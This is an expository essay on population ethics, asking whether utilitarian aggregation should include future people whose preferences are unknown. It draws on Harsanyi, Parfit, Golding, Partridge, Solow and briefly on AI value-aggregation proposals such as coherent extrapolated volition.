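# Whether a utilitarian sum should count future people whose preferences are unknown

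## What a utilitarian aggregate is and who can be counted in it

Utilitarianism is a family of moral theories that rank outcomes by the sum of people's utilities, with a higher sum being better. A utilitarian aggregate is the function that adds up those utilities to produce the ranking, and a person has standing if their utility is included in the sum. Ethicists and welfare economists have long disputed whether people who do not exist yet should have standing, and the question is harder when nobody alive can say what those people will want.

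An example from environmental ethics shows why this matters. In 1973 Martin Krieger asked what was wrong with plastic trees and guessed that very little was, since the way people experience nature depends on their society. The political philosopher Brian Barry later imagined descendants who are happy with artificial lawns, plastic trees and electronic birds. Zwarthoed's *Should Future Generations be content with Plastic Trees and Singing Electronic Birds?* adds that these descendants live at least as comfortably as the Western middle class does today, that machines do the work plants and animals used to do, and that the lack of living things leaves nobody's preferences less satisfied.

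In a simplified example, a government can either keep the world's remaining forests or clear them and spend the proceeds on medical research. Eight billion people are alive, and each prefers keeping the forests by one unit of utility. Eighty billion will live later, and each would prefer the medical research by a fifth of a unit. If the sum includes only the living, keeping the forests wins by 8 billion units, but if it includes everyone, clearing them wins by 16 billion units to 8 billion. The figures are invented, but even a faint preference among later people wins if there are enough of them. The result therefore depends on whether the eighty billion belong in the sum, given that the government cannot ask them what they prefer and may guess wrong.

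### Preferences, utility and welfare

A preference ranks one outcome above another, or ranks them equally if the person is indifferent. A utilitarian sum also needs a measure of how much someone prefers one outcome to another, which a ranking alone doesn't provide. The standard way to get this measure uses gambles, which Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025) illustrate with fruit in *Harsanyi’s Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*. Suppose you like bananas most and coconuts least, with strawberries in between. The banana is assigned the number 1 and the coconut 0. The strawberry's number is the probability *s* at which you would be indifferent between a strawberry for certain and a gamble that yields a banana with probability *s* and a coconut otherwise. If you would give up the strawberry for a slim chance of a banana, *s* is low.

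A utility function assigns such a number to every outcome. It exists only if the person's preferences obey four axioms. The person must be able to compare any two gambles. If they prefer A to B and B to C, they must prefer A to C. Mixing the same chance of a third outcome into two gambles must not change which one they prefer. And no outcome may be so good or so bad that even the smallest chance of it outweighs any difference between other outcomes. If the preferences meet these conditions, preferred options have higher utilities, and a gamble's utility is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes. The zero and the unit are still arbitrary, as they are on a thermometer.

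These numbers record what a person wants, which may not be good for them. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) objects to building AI systems that serve people's aggregated preferences partly because the aggregate may fail to track welfare, or value of any kind. Welfare is how well a life goes for the person who lives it. To count future people's welfare, we can use our own standard of a good life. We can be fairly confident, for example, that hunger and untreated illness will be bad for people living two hundred years from now. But to count their preferences, we have to judge outcomes by what they themselves will want.

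Zwarthoed recounts that Barry first considered preserving future people's chance of a good life "as we conceive it", then rejected this as presumptuous and unfair, and settled on a good life by their own conception. In the case of the trees, where future people live without other living things and do not miss them, a preference measure cannot show any loss. A good-life measure can, but only because it includes present people's judgement.

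Unknown values are a bigger problem for a sum of preferences than for a sum of welfare. Preferences can also extend beyond the life of the person who has them. Someone can want a forest to stand, a religion to die out, or a continent to be filled with some project we would find pointless, and a sum of preferences counts all of these. Most of the philosophical literature on future people is about well-being, so its arguments that future lives matter don't by themselves show that future preferences matter.

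### What Harsanyi proved

With a utility function for each person, the aggregate is

W = u₁ + u₂ + … + u_N

where u₁ is the first person's utility and N is the number of people. Utilitarians from Bentham onwards mostly took the addition for granted. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave an argument for it, which rests on three assumptions. Each individual ranks gambles in line with the axioms above. The moral ranking, which says which gambles are better overall, obeys them too. And the two levels connect through a principle that Gustafsson and Kowalczyk call Ex-Ante Pareto: if one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall, and if it is also better for someone, it is better overall. From these it follows that the moral ranking goes by a sum of individual utilities.

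Their version of the proof uses two people, Ann and Bob. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both like bananas most and coconuts least. On the moral scale, giving each of them a banana is worth 1, giving each a coconut is worth 0, and giving Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry is worth some unknown amount *x*. The proof compares two coin tosses. In the first, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both a coconut. In the second, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry. In both tosses, Ann has an even chance of an apple or a coconut and Bob has an even chance of a strawberry or a coconut, so by Ex-Ante Pareto the tosses are equally good.

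The toss where they win or lose together is worth half of *x*. In the other toss, one outcome gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut. Bob gets a coconut whatever happens to Ann, so we can value this outcome using Ann's own scale. If her utility for an apple is *a*, the outcome is worth *a* times *w*, where *w* is the moral value of giving Ann a banana and Bob a coconut. By the same reasoning, the outcome that favours Bob is worth *s* times *v*, where *v* is the moral value of giving Bob the banana and Ann the coconut. Setting the tosses equal and cancelling the halves gives *x* = *aw* + *sv*. This is a weighted sum, but each person's unit was arbitrary, so we can choose units that make both weights 1 and write an unweighted sum.

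How much this theorem supports utilitarianism is disputed. Amartya Sen objected that its utilities represent preferences over gambles and need not be proportional to well-being. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk concede this. If utility were the square root of well-being, total utility would be higher with two people at five units of well-being each than with one at ten and one at zero. Ranking outcomes by that total would favour the worse off, so it would not be utilitarian. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, answer Sen by starting from a utilitarian ranking of riskless outcomes. They show that any observer who meets Harsanyi's conditions must then rank by a weighted variant of that utilitarian sum. According to *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation* (2025), a decision-maker who violates the Pareto principle only slightly still ranks outcomes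 by something close to a weighted sum.

Sen's gap between utility and well-being is less of a worry for someone who means to add preferences anyway. The more important points are that the theorem does not fix the weights *w* and *v*, and that the Pareto principle is about what is good "for everyone", so someone must decide who counts before applying it.

Harsanyi (2008), in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, remarks that maximising the sum of utilities and maximising the average are equivalent as long as the number of individuals does not change, and sets population policy aside as the exception. Greaves, in *Population axiology*, makes the more general point that a utilitarian who can compare all outcomes containing the same people must still decide whether to use the total, the average or something else when the people differ. Harsanyi also expected us to misjudge other people's utilities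 most when their culture is far from ours, and a distant generation is an extreme case of this.

Later theorists have extended the result to populations of varying size, but each extension is a further theorem. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson's *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* (2003) characterises the fixed-population case and then extends it. *Expectational Total Utilitarianism Is Implied by Social and Individual Dominance* (2023) makes a similar extension from different assumptions. McCarthy, Mikkola and Thomas's *Utilitarianism with and without Expected Utility* also proves the two cases separately, by placing everyone's prospects in one common ranking. This is a strong assumption to make about people who may rank lives by standards we do not share. Someone can accept everything Harsanyi proved in 1955 and still doubt that the eighty billion belong in the sum.

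### Who could be on the list

The people a utilitarian sum might count fall into four classes. Present people are alive when someone makes the decision. Necessary future people will exist whatever the decision is, while contingent future people will exist only if the decision goes a certain way. Merely possible people could have existed but never will. The decision can turn contingent people into merely possible ones. If the government clears the forests, for example, the people who would have been born only in a forested world become merely possible.

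Greaves describes three theories about who counts, all of which try to capture the idea that outcomes matter only through the people they affect. Presentists count only present people, and she finds few if any serious defenders of that view. Necessitarians also count necessary future people. Actualists count everyone who in fact ever lives. She states the theories in terms of well-being, but they can also be applied to preferences. In *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*, Wei Dai considers whose preferences an imagined AI could add up: those of everyone who exists in the history it is evaluating, everyone alive when it decides, or everyone alive at one fixed date. If it counts everyone in the history it is evaluating, the people in the sum change from one outcome to the next, which never happens in Harsanyi's set-up.

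Dai also mentions the economist Robin Hanson, whose approach would include the dead and people who could exist but never do. A commenter on the post pointed out that if this meant giving every logically possible utility function equal weight, the functions would cancel out, because each has an exact opposite. Merely possible people can therefore affect an aggregate of preferences only if someone first selects some of them over others.

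Necessary future people, who will exist whatever we do, raise fewer difficulties, but there are probably not many of them. Derek Parfit argued that our actions change which people are later born, which Gaba, in *Environmental Ethics and Our Moral Relationship to Future Generations*, calls a sort of uncertainty principle. Over a century or two, a decision about the world's forests would change who meets whom and when they have children. Somebody will almost certainly be alive in 2300, but who is alive then depends almost entirely on what we do, so nearly all of the eighty billion are contingent.

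### Direct and indirect inclusion

A utilitarian sum can include future people directly or indirectly. Direct inclusion gives each future person a utility term, u, for their own preferences. Indirect inclusion gives terms only to present people, so future people count only as far as present people care about them. Several commenters on Dai's post favored indirect inclusion, observing that many people now alive have altruistic preferences that already cover later generations.

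The direct and indirect sums can differ greatly. Suppose concern for their descendants halves each living person's preference for the forests, from one unit to a half. The indirect sum still favors keeping the forests, by 4 billion units. If the later population is 800 billion instead of 80 billion, its side of the direct sum grows from 16 billion units to 160 billion, but the indirect sum changes only if living people care about the extra numbers. Living people may also care about the wrong thing from their descendants' point of view. For example, a parent can want a child to flourish without wanting the child's opinions to prevail.

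Several arguments about future people's standing were first made about an indirect proposal, coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, Yudkowsky (2004) proposes that a very powerful AI should act on what humanity's extrapolated volitions agree on. A person's extrapolated volition is what they would want if they were better informed and more reflective. For example, if Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A when the diamond is in box B, his extrapolated volition is box B. Yudkowsky describes CEV as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster", and had grown up further together. He starts from the volitions of the people now living, who numbered six billion when he wrote. He expected trillions of future lives or far more and thought they might well seem weightier, but he held that at least some of the key decisions rightly belong to the living.

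### Three meanings of "unknown"

Gaba suggests that future people become a distinct moral problem only about eighty to a hundred years from now, because until then we can still imagine what they will value. After that, their preferences are unknown, but "unknown" can describe three different situations.

Future people's preferences may be fixed but unknown to us. For example, the people of 2300 may care about forests to some definite degree whatever we do. We can then estimate their preferences and hedge against being wrong. Zwarthoed describes the hedge as leaving more options open, which raises the chance that one of them will suit future people.

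Future people's preferences may also be unknown because they are not settled yet. What a civilisation comes to value can depend on accidents and on choices that nobody has made, and in that case better evidence could not reveal its preferences. Yudkowsky uses the term "spread" both for wants that depend on quantum chance and for wants that are determined but too hard to compute. Where humanity's course is unsettled in this way, he would have the AI leave options open and wait.

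Finally, future people's preferences may depend on what we do now, which Gaba lists as a separate difficulty from our ignorance of the future. The forest example has so far given the eighty billion the same preference under either choice. If their preferences instead depend on the choice, people who grow up with plastic trees would not miss the real ones and would be glad of the medicine, while people who grow up with forests might become attached to them. The later population would then approve of whichever option the government picked, and the direct sum would favor that option after the fact. Leaving more options open does not help here either. As Zwarthoed points out, people left with only one option might be just as satisfied with it, so a concern for satisfied preferences gives no reason to leave them more.

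How much preferences adapt in this way is an empirical question. According to the biophilia hypothesis, humans have an innate attraction to living things that growing up among plastic trees would not remove. Zwarthoed reports that the evidence so far instead favours an inborn fear of some animals and plants, and that culture and education shape how much people want contact with nature.

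## The case for counting future people equally

Not knowing what people in 2300 will want makes it harder to include them in a utilitarian sum, but is not in itself a reason to leave them out. Four main arguments support counting them on the same terms as people alive now. The oldest is that it makes no moral difference when someone lives.

### When someone lives

In *The Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick asks how far utilitarians should consider posterity when its interests conflict with those of the living. He assumes that a utilitarian aims at happiness in general, whoever has it, and that the time at which a person exists "cannot affect the value of his happiness from a universal point of view". If both premises are true, the interests of posterity matter to a utilitarian as much as those of contemporaries. The one exception Sidgwick allows is that we may give later people less weight because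 their existence and our effects on them are less certain.

The philosopher and economist Frank Ramsey relied on the same idea when he worked out how much of its income a nation should save. Ramsey (1928), in *A Mathematical Theory of Saving*, calls it "ethically indefensible" to discount later enjoyments relative to earlier ones, and blames the practice on weak imagination. Economists have since named a formula after him:

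r = δ + ηg

Here r is the yearly return a project must earn to justify giving up consumption today, g is the growth rate of consumption, and η measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer. The remaining term, δ, is the rate at which utility itself loses weight just because it comes later. Impartiality over time requires only that δ be zero. Someone who accepts impartiality can still discount future money, since a richer person gains less from an extra pound.

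In *‘The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿’?*, Mogensen traces a well-known dispute about how fast to cut carbon emissions mainly to disagreement over discounting. The economist William Nordhaus sets δ at 1.5 per cent a year, while Nicholas Stern sets it at 0.1 per cent to account only for the chance that humanity dies out. The choice of rate would decide the forest example if the eighty billion people who slightly prefer medical research all lived two hundred years from now. At Stern's rate, their 16 billion units would shrink to about 13 billion, still more than the 8 billion units for the forests. At Nordhaus's rate, they would shrink to about 0.8 billion, so the sum would favour the forests.

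In *Energy Policy and the Further Future*, Parfit argues that people who discount the future are usually concerned with something else that only roughly correlates with time. Distant effects are often less likely, for example, and our successors may be richer than we are. He advises discounting directly for probability or wealth instead. If we expect someone to find a remedy for radiation poisoning within four hundred years, we can worry less about a leak then because it would probably kill fewer people, but each death would matter as much as one today. He points out that nobody wants to discount effects for their distance in space, at n per cent per yard.

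Counting future people equally can require large sacrifices. By Ramsey's rule, a family with an income of £500 a year should save about £300 of it. Parfit replies that there may well be a limit to what one generation must give up for later ones, but that such a limit does not make later benefits smaller. Suppose we could prevent either a minor catastrophe soon or a major one much later, with the same sacrifice. A discount rate might give us a reason to prevent the minor one instead of the major one, but a limit on sacrifice would not.

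Mogensen's objection is about partiality. He cares more about his wife than about other people without thinking that they have a lower moral status. In the same way, he argues, we may care more about our children than our grandchildren, and less about each generation after that. Parfit had considered this and replied that the discount should level off, since it is hard to see why the sixteenth generation should count for less than the fifteenth. He also thought the discount should not apply to grave harms. Mogensen is not convinced by the point about harms, because most people would think it much worse to divert a runaway trolley onto one person if that person were their own child.

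Partiality is a good reason to doubt that each generation must treat all later ones as it treats itself. It is a weaker reason to change the sum if the sum is meant to rank outcomes from Sidgwick's universal point of view, which ignores personal ties. Mogensen replies that economists need not use their sums that way and can include a generation's special ties in them. Even then, later people keep some weight, and the reduction doesn't depend on whether we know their preferences.

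### A say for everyone a decision affects

Political theorists have approached the question through the boundary problem, the problem of deciding who should take part in which democratic decisions. In *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, Arrhenius defends the all-affected principle, that people relevantly affected by a decision should have some influence over it. He imagines the US government planning a nuclear test whose fallout will land on Nevada or, if the test takes place near the border, on Mexico. The government holds a referendum, and American voters choose Mexico. If existing borders settle who may vote, there was nothing undemocratic about this. Arrhenius takes the case to show that borders are the wrong test, because they can exclude the people a decision hurts.

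The all-affected principle holds that people affected by a decision should have influence over it. Decisions about forests, climate or nuclear waste will affect people living in 2300, so they should have influence too. The usual rival principle gives a say only to people bound by the resulting laws. It would give the Danes no say over Swedish nuclear plants, although some are just across the water from Copenhagen. In *Enfranchising all subjected*, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) conclude that this rival is best treated as part of the all-affected principle, which has to supplement it in any case.

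One practical objection to the all-affected principle is that the unborn cannot vote. Arrhenius generally answers such objections by separating an ideal from a method of making decisions. A utilitarian who cannot calculate every consequence can still use utilitarianism to judge which rules of thumb work best. Similarly, we can use the all-affected principle to judge institutions even if none could fully satisfy it. He mentions that proxies could represent future generations.

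Some people deny that the unborn should have a say at all. *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence* (Baum 2020) quotes the economist Stephen Marglin, who took it as an axiom that a democratic government reflects only the preferences of present members of the body politic. Parfit replies that people who argue this way confuse the question of whether a government may override its voters with the question of whether the voters are right. If a majority wanted to wage an aggressive war and cared nothing for the foreigners it would kill, a democrat might say the government should obey, but the majority would still be wrong not to care.

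Parfit's distinction also limits how far a utilitarian can rely on the all-affected principle, which concerns who should have power rather than which outcomes are better. Arrhenius doubts that the principle follows from utilitarianism, because excluding some people from a vote could raise total happiness if the rest gained more than the excluded lost. However, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Who Decides who Gets to Decide?*, he thinks people should have more power over a decision the more it affects them, and a sum of utilities similarly gives more weight to stronger preferences.

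Philosophers also disagree about whether we affect distant generations at all. Tännsjö, in *Future People, the All Affected Principle, and the Limits of the Aggregation*, holds that we cannot affect people who live several generations after us, so the all affected principle does not require us to include them. A nuclear leak could obviously make them ill, but his claim is more plausible if affecting someone means making them better or worse off than they would otherwise have been, because most of these people would otherwise not have existed. Angell and Huseby (2020), in *The All Affected Principle*, ask whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect a person's interests before the person gets a say. For contingent people, requiring an actual effect is circular. The people who will be born if the government clears the forests are affected only if it clears them, so we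 would need to know the decision before we could say who should influence it. Requiring only a possible effect avoids this circularity, but includes everyone who could be born under any option.

### Where the exclusions would stop

Robin Hanson gave a different argument in the comments on Wei Dai's post, *The Preference Utilitarian's Time Inconsistency Problem*. He thinks of morality as a deal and asks how many parties it covers. The possibilities range from a dictator imposing whatever he wants at the moment to a deal that covers every creature that has ever existed or could exist. Hanson warned that anything short of the widest deal "may be a slippery slope". The people building an AI would first ignore possible creatures, then future ones, then animals, then perhaps people with low IQs and people who do not respect Western values, until only they and their friends counted. He asked what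 other principle could separate the creatures who count from those who don't.

The argument has two premises. The first, that every exclusion needs a principle behind it, is hard to deny. The second is that any principle strong enough to exclude future people would also exclude others we want to count. This is true of some principles. If future people don't count because they can do nothing for us in return, then neither do most animals or people with severe disabilities. But if they don't count because they don't exist yet, that reason doesn't exclude animals or foreigners, who do exist. People also exclude one group without going on to exclude others. Baum notes that about a quarter of humanity is under fifteen and that democracies keep children from voting. Nobody thinks this commits democracies to disenfranchising adults with unpopular opinions.

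A defender of Hanson can answer that "they don't exist yet" is no explanation of why the difference matters. A child who will be born next year doesn't exist yet either, but few people think this makes it acceptable to bury something poisonous under the child's future school. This is a fair reply, but it relies on impartiality over time. On its own, the line-drawing argument puts the burden of proof on whoever wants to exclude someone.

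Even Hanson's widest deal has to exclude some possible preferences, because giving every possible set equal weight would make them cancel out. One natural place to draw the line is between people who will exist at some time and people who never will, because only the first group will ever have preferences that anyone can satisfy or frustrate. That would include all actual future people, but it would not give them equal weight. Hanson did not want equal weights. He would weight the parties by what they, or others who care about them, bring to the deal.

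### Values in a changing population

Some critics of coherent extrapolated volition have argued that values are like height. Height varies within a population, and the average can rise over generations even though no adult grows, because the people who are born differ from the people who die. If values change in the same way, human values are an average across a varied and changing population, not a fixed set to discover. Most of the people who will hold human values over the next thousand years are unborn. In the forest example, 8 billion of the 88 billion people are alive now. A designer who consulted only those 8 billion would be treating a small, unrepresentative sample as the whole population.

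Someone can accept all of this and still want to serve the living. The argument describes how values are spread over time, and caring about what present people want is not a sampling error. The argument has more force against a proposal made on behalf of humanity, such as Yudkowsky's. Anyone who makes such a proposal should be able to explain why "humanity" means the people alive in one particular year.

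Supporters of CEV answer that if enough living people, on reflection, want values to go on changing, an AI that serves the living will let them change. That may be so, but it would include later values only indirectly. The comparison with height also gives no reason to expect later values to be better, since average height can fall as well as rise. The claim that they will be better belongs to a separate argument about moral progress.

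### How much depends on it

Baum writes that it is hard to overstate how much is at stake in deciding whether future generations have standing, because later people could vastly outnumber us. The Earth should stay habitable for a few billion more years, and other parts of the universe for much longer. Research on how people think about time generally finds that they value future generations less than the present one, so an AI that learned its values only from living people would probably give later generations little consideration. Baum is less worried about leaving out children, because their parents have standing and invest heavily in them.

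Figures from Thornley's *A Fission Problem for Person-Affecting Views* show how many future people there could be. If ten billion people live in each century for the next billion years, that makes 10¹⁷ lives, or more than twelve million for every person alive today. If a sum counted them all equally, a preference they all shared would outweigh the opposing preference of everyone alive today, even if each future person's preference were only a ten-millionth as strong.

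This makes the decision about standing important, but it does not show which decision is right. Wrongly leaving future people's preferences out of the sum would be an enormous mistake, but so would wrongly including them, because the living would then lose nearly every disagreement to people whose preferences should not have counted. Baum's examples support only part of his case. He describes a present generation that uses up natural resources and pollutes ecosystems, leaving its descendants to struggle with the damage. These are harms to welfare, and an AI designed to maximise the welfare of all sentient beings, which Baum discusses as an alternative to one that aggregates people's ethical views, would avoid them without including anyone's opinions about forests or religion.

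Beckstead (2013) defends a similar claim about stakes at greater length in *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future*. He argues that the general course of our descendants' development over millions, billions and trillions of years matters most in expectation. He too is talking about good and bad consequences for the world. His argument relies on assumptions beyond impartiality over time, such as that further periods of good life add value to history as a whole.

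### From welfare to preferences

The argument from impartiality has the longest history and probably the widest support. Even John Rawls, the best-known critic of utilitarianism in the last century, rejected discounting future well-being for time alone. But Sidgwick was writing about happiness and Parfit about harms and benefits, so neither shows that future people's preferences belong in the sum. Ramsey did add up the enjoyments of successive generations, but he assumed that they all have "the same system of preferences" and that no later generation would selfishly use up the savings. His model therefore excludes the hard case for a sum of preferences, in which later people want something we would find pointless.

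Impartiality over time means that if something matters when a living person has it, it matters just as much when a later person has it. This supports counting future people's preferences equally only if satisfying preferences matters in itself. Preference utilitarians already believe that it does for living people, so they need little further argument to include future people. Someone who thinks that only happiness matters, or only how well a life goes, has no reason to count future people's preferences in themselves. Such a person might let a community in 2300 have its plastic trees because this would make people happy, but give no weight to the same community's wish that a distant planet be covered in them.

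If the date at which someone lives is irrelevant, the dead should count as well, which may be further than preference utilitarians wanted to go. This causes no trouble in a sum of welfare, since nothing we do now can change how happy a medieval farmer was. But if the farmer wanted a certain forest to stand for ever, we can still satisfy or frustrate that preference today. Hanson includes the dead, but most people would not want their ancestors' preferences to outweigh their own on religion or marriage. One way to avoid this is to count a preference only if someone still holds it when the outcome comes about. That rule excludes the farmer's wish but includes the wishes of people in 2300 about the world of 2300. It is not arbitrary, but it does not follow from impartiality, and people who want their own wills carried out will not like it.

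The all-affected principle seems to offer a more direct argument, because influence has to do with what people want. Arrhenius suggests that a person has some influence over a choice between A and B if there is a possible set of everyone's preferences in which the group chooses A if and only if that person prefers A. Future people whose preferences are unknown cannot meet this condition. A government can guess what people in 2300 will want, but its guess will be the same whatever they actually want, so its decision doesn't depend on their real preferences. It could appoint a trustee to protect their health and safety, but the trustee would be acting for their welfare rather than on their preferences.

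### People who will exist only if we choose them

All four arguments treat future people as a definite group. But nearly all future people are contingent, meaning that whether they exist depends on what we do, and many philosophers think that contingent people do not have the kind of claim on us that living people have. Thornley calls theories of this sort person-affecting views, and defines them as views on which the moral importance of people's welfare depends on when they exist or on whether they would exist regardless of what we do.

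In his example, you can donate $4,500 to a malaria charity and save a child, who will then live for another 70 years, or donate it to an organisation that works on nuclear risk and raise the chance that humanity survives this century by one in ten quadrillion. If survival would lead to 10¹⁷ further lives of 70 years each, the second donation adds 700 years of life in expectation, compared with 70 for the first. Many people still think you should save the child. A person-affecting theorist can explain this by saying that the child already exists, while the future people need never exist.

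Person-affecting views usually rest on two claims: one outcome cannot be better than another unless it is better for someone, and existing cannot be better for a person than never existing. Together they imply that creating a happy person does not make the world better, although making an existing person happy does. Person-affecting theorists can also avoid an extreme demand of total utilitarianism, that people now alive should accept lives barely worth living for even a one-in-a-million increase in the chance of Thornley's enormous good future.

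These claims face what Parfit called the non-identity problem. Suppose we use up the world's resources, and people in 2300 have hard lives that are still worth living. Under a more careful policy, different people would have been born instead, so the people who do exist cannot complain that we made them worse off. If an outcome can be worse only by being worse for someone, then using up the resources was not worse than conserving them. Thornley's simplest case has one possible person with a welfare of 100 and another with a welfare of 1. On what he calls narrow views, it is permissible to create either. Most people think we should create the one with higher welfare, and that we should conserve the resources.

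Person-affecting theorists disagree about how much future people count. Presentists give them no weight. Necessitarians give full weight to future people who will exist whatever we do, such as a child conceived last month and due next spring, but that protects hardly anyone in 2300. Many theorists also accept an asymmetry about people whose existence depends on our choices: the suffering of those with bad lives counts in full, although the happiness of those with good lives does not. Without this asymmetry, they would have to say that it is wrong to impose a small burden on the living to prevent a huge number of miserable lives.

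Thornley thinks these views lose most of their appeal when we consider cases where one person divides into several, each continuous with the original. Their defenders must either give up the spirit of the idea that outcomes matter only through their effects on people, or accept new versions of the extreme demands they hoped to avoid. Beckstead, who considers the views as a possible objection to his own argument, also finds that they face "extreme difficulties".

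The version Thornley calls wide does the most for distant generations. On this view, we pair people across the two outcomes, first matching each person who exists in both with themselves and then matching the remaining people with one another. If eighty billion people will live later whether or not the government clears the forests, each person in one future has a counterpart in the other, and all eighty billion count as fully as if they were going to exist anyway. This works well for welfare, because we can compare how two counterparts fare on a single scale. It works less well for preferences, because if one counterpart would love the forests and the other would be glad to see them go, we still don't know which preference to put in the sum.

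## Whether we can owe anything to people whose values we do not know

A utilitarian who doesn't know what later people will want has trouble adding up their preferences. The philosopher Martin Golding went further in his 1972 article *Obligations to Future Generations*, arguing that we may owe remote generations very little because we cannot tell whether they will share our idea of a good life. By future generations he meant people with whom we cannot expect to "share a common life", which excludes our children and grandchildren. *What Do We Owe Posterity?* (Partridge, 1981) adopts the same definition.

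### Golding's argument

Golding starts from the idea that people have obligations to one another as members of a moral community. Some communities rest on an explicit agreement that sets what members owe. Others grow out of arrangements in which each member benefits from the efforts of the rest. People who are never alive at the same time cannot make an agreement, and later people can do nothing for earlier ones, so remote generations cannot join our community in either way. They can belong to it only if they share our idea of what makes a human life good.

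We don't know whether future people will share our idea of a good life. If theirs is very different, we don't know what to desire for them, and leaving them what we would have wanted ourselves might do them no good. Such a difference becomes more likely the further ahead we look, so our obligation weakens with distance. Gaba quotes Golding as saying that the nearer a generation is, the more likely it is that "our conception of the good life is relevant ...".

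The argument makes two claims, one about who belongs and one about what we can know. A utilitarian will reject the first, since a sum of utilities can include people whether or not they share anyone's ideals. The second is harder to dismiss. In *Future Generations*, Partridge (2001) lists it among the difficulties for utilitarianism itself, noting that we cannot easily calculate the utility of providing for people whose tastes and preferences we don't know.

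### Who belongs to a moral community

Whether obligations hold only within a moral community depends partly on what "obligation" means. Partridge uses the word only for voluntary commitments between identifiable people. He agrees that we have no obligations to future people in this sense, but thinks we can still have duties to them. Hubin (1976), in *Justice and Future Generations*, makes a similar distinction. People sometimes say that we owe it to dead authors to interpret them in the most plausible way their words allow. Hubin takes this as shorthand for a duty that concerns the authors but is not owed to them, and he thinks we likewise have duties of justice concerning future people. Golding's premise is plausible if it is about obligations in the narrow sense, but we might still have a duty not to poison people in 2300.

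If the premise covers every moral requirement, it excludes too much. Gaba remarks that probably every book denying rights to animals begins with the author's assurance that he or she would never kick a dog. Kicking dogs is wrong even though they don't share our conception of the good life. Partridge points out that we also put many living people at risk without knowing anything about their tastes, and nobody thinks our ignorance makes this acceptable. A factory owner doesn't need to know the religion of the people downstream to know that dumping solvent into the river is wrong.

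Hubin complains in a footnote that Golding's account leads to "an odd and undesirable form of relativism". He does not develop the charge, but one way to develop it is that if we owe things only to people who share our ideal, then what we owe depends on what our ideal happens to be. A society whose idea of the good life included owning slaves would owe nothing to descendants who had come to find slavery abhorrent. Gradual change raises another problem. Suppose ideals shift slowly, so that each generation shares enough with the next to owe it a decent world, but the first and the tenth share nothing. The first generation would then be permitted to leave behind a poison that harms only the tenth.

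Hubin's own theory is open to a similar complaint, because it makes duties regarding future people depend on what people feel, much as Golding's makes them depend on what people believe. Hubin borrows Rawls's method of asking which principles people would choose if they didn't know certain facts about themselves, and he assumes that parents see their children's well-being as essential to their own. The choosers will then protect the next generation, since any of them might turn out to be a parent. But Hubin accepts that if people cared nothing for the next generation, there would be no duty of justice regarding it.

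Another option is to keep Golding's community but make it easier to join. Partridge describes the political theorist Avner de-Shalit's proposal that generations need only share a framework for moral debate, even if they reach different conclusions. For example, the people who drafted the US Constitution in 1787 wrote it for themselves and their posterity, and the Supreme Court still argues within its terms. De-Shalit concedes that the framework itself changes, and that eventually it becomes doubtful whether later people belong to the same community. His proposal therefore includes more generations than Golding's but still not all of them, and some of what we leave behind will last longer than any constitution.

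### What almost anyone will need

We may reasonably want some things for remote generations even if they don't share our ideals. "Whatever their tastes in music and poetry", Partridge writes, our descendants will need farmland and watersheds to supply their food and water, and protection from nuclear and ultraviolet radiation. Barry's *Sustainability and Intergenerational Justice* (1997) makes the same point about what he calls vital interests. We can know that a good life will require adequate food, clean drinking water, clothing, housing, health care and education, even though we cannot imagine in detail what later people will think a good life is.

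This reply is about welfare, but it applies to preferences better than most arguments about welfare do, because health and safety are useful for almost any purpose. A composer and a missionary want different things, but kidney failure would hinder both. Some people are exceptions, such as someone who hopes to die a martyr or wants humanity to end. But if we knew nothing else about a person, it would still be reasonable to guess that they would rather not be poisoned.

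Partridge accepts that we are ignorant of a great deal. Earlier generations could not have known that we would need germanium for semiconductors, and any sacrifices they made to store whale oil for us would have been wasted. But he thinks we can know four things about future people. They will be human, with human bodily needs. They will be moral agents who can reason and choose between possible futures. They will need a functioning ecosystem, and they will need stable institutions and enough knowledge and skill to get through crises.

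Some predictions about what future people will need are safer than others. Zwarthoed imagines a world of plastic trees in which artificial soil stabilisers, carbon sinks and synthetic proteins replace the ecosystem. People there need food and a tolerable climate, but living things are only one way of supplying these. Over very long periods, even the prediction that our descendants will have bodies like ours could turn out wrong. In general, the more closely we tie a need to one way of meeting it, the more likely it is that later technology will make the prediction wrong. For example, people who once predicted that later generations would need whale oil would have been wrong.

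Gaba, by contrast, thinks concern for the future expresses our own benevolence and does not answer to claims that later people have on us. He concludes that we should judge our actions by the life we would like them to have, without trying to predict what endless generations will prefer. This gives us a reason to act even when we cannot guess their values, but no reason to include their preferences in the utilitarian sum, because the vision we act on is ours.

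### Leaving a general capacity

If needs are easier to predict than the means of meeting them, it makes little sense to set aside a share of each resource for every generation. Partridge calculates that if we divided the world's petroleum equally among all generations far into the future, each share would be about a cupful. He thinks we should instead leave later people a way to get energy, which is what petroleum gives us.

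In *An Almost Practical Step Toward Sustainability* (1992), the economist Robert Solow makes this kind of replacement the general rule. He argues that we must conserve "a generalized capacity to produce economic well-being". He calls a path sustainable if it gives every generation the option of being as well off as its predecessors. We value most natural resources for what they do, so we may use them up if we replace them with something that does as much for people, such as machinery, technical knowledge or education. This rule is attractive when we don't know later people's tastes, because they can use a general capacity for whatever purposes they have.

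Solow also explains how to account for the resources we use up. Each unit we extract counts as a loss equal to its value in production minus the cost of extracting one more unit. Suppose a country pumps a billion barrels of oil in a year, each barrel is worth $80 to producers, and the last one costs $50 to pump. The country has run down its endowment by $30 billion, and it has to add at least that much to its other capital to avoid living at the expense of later people.

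This only works if other capital can replace the resource. Solow assumes that it always can, though at a rising cost. Otherwise, he says, the economy would be like a watch that its owner can wind only once, and the only choice would be between a short happy life and a longer unhappy one.

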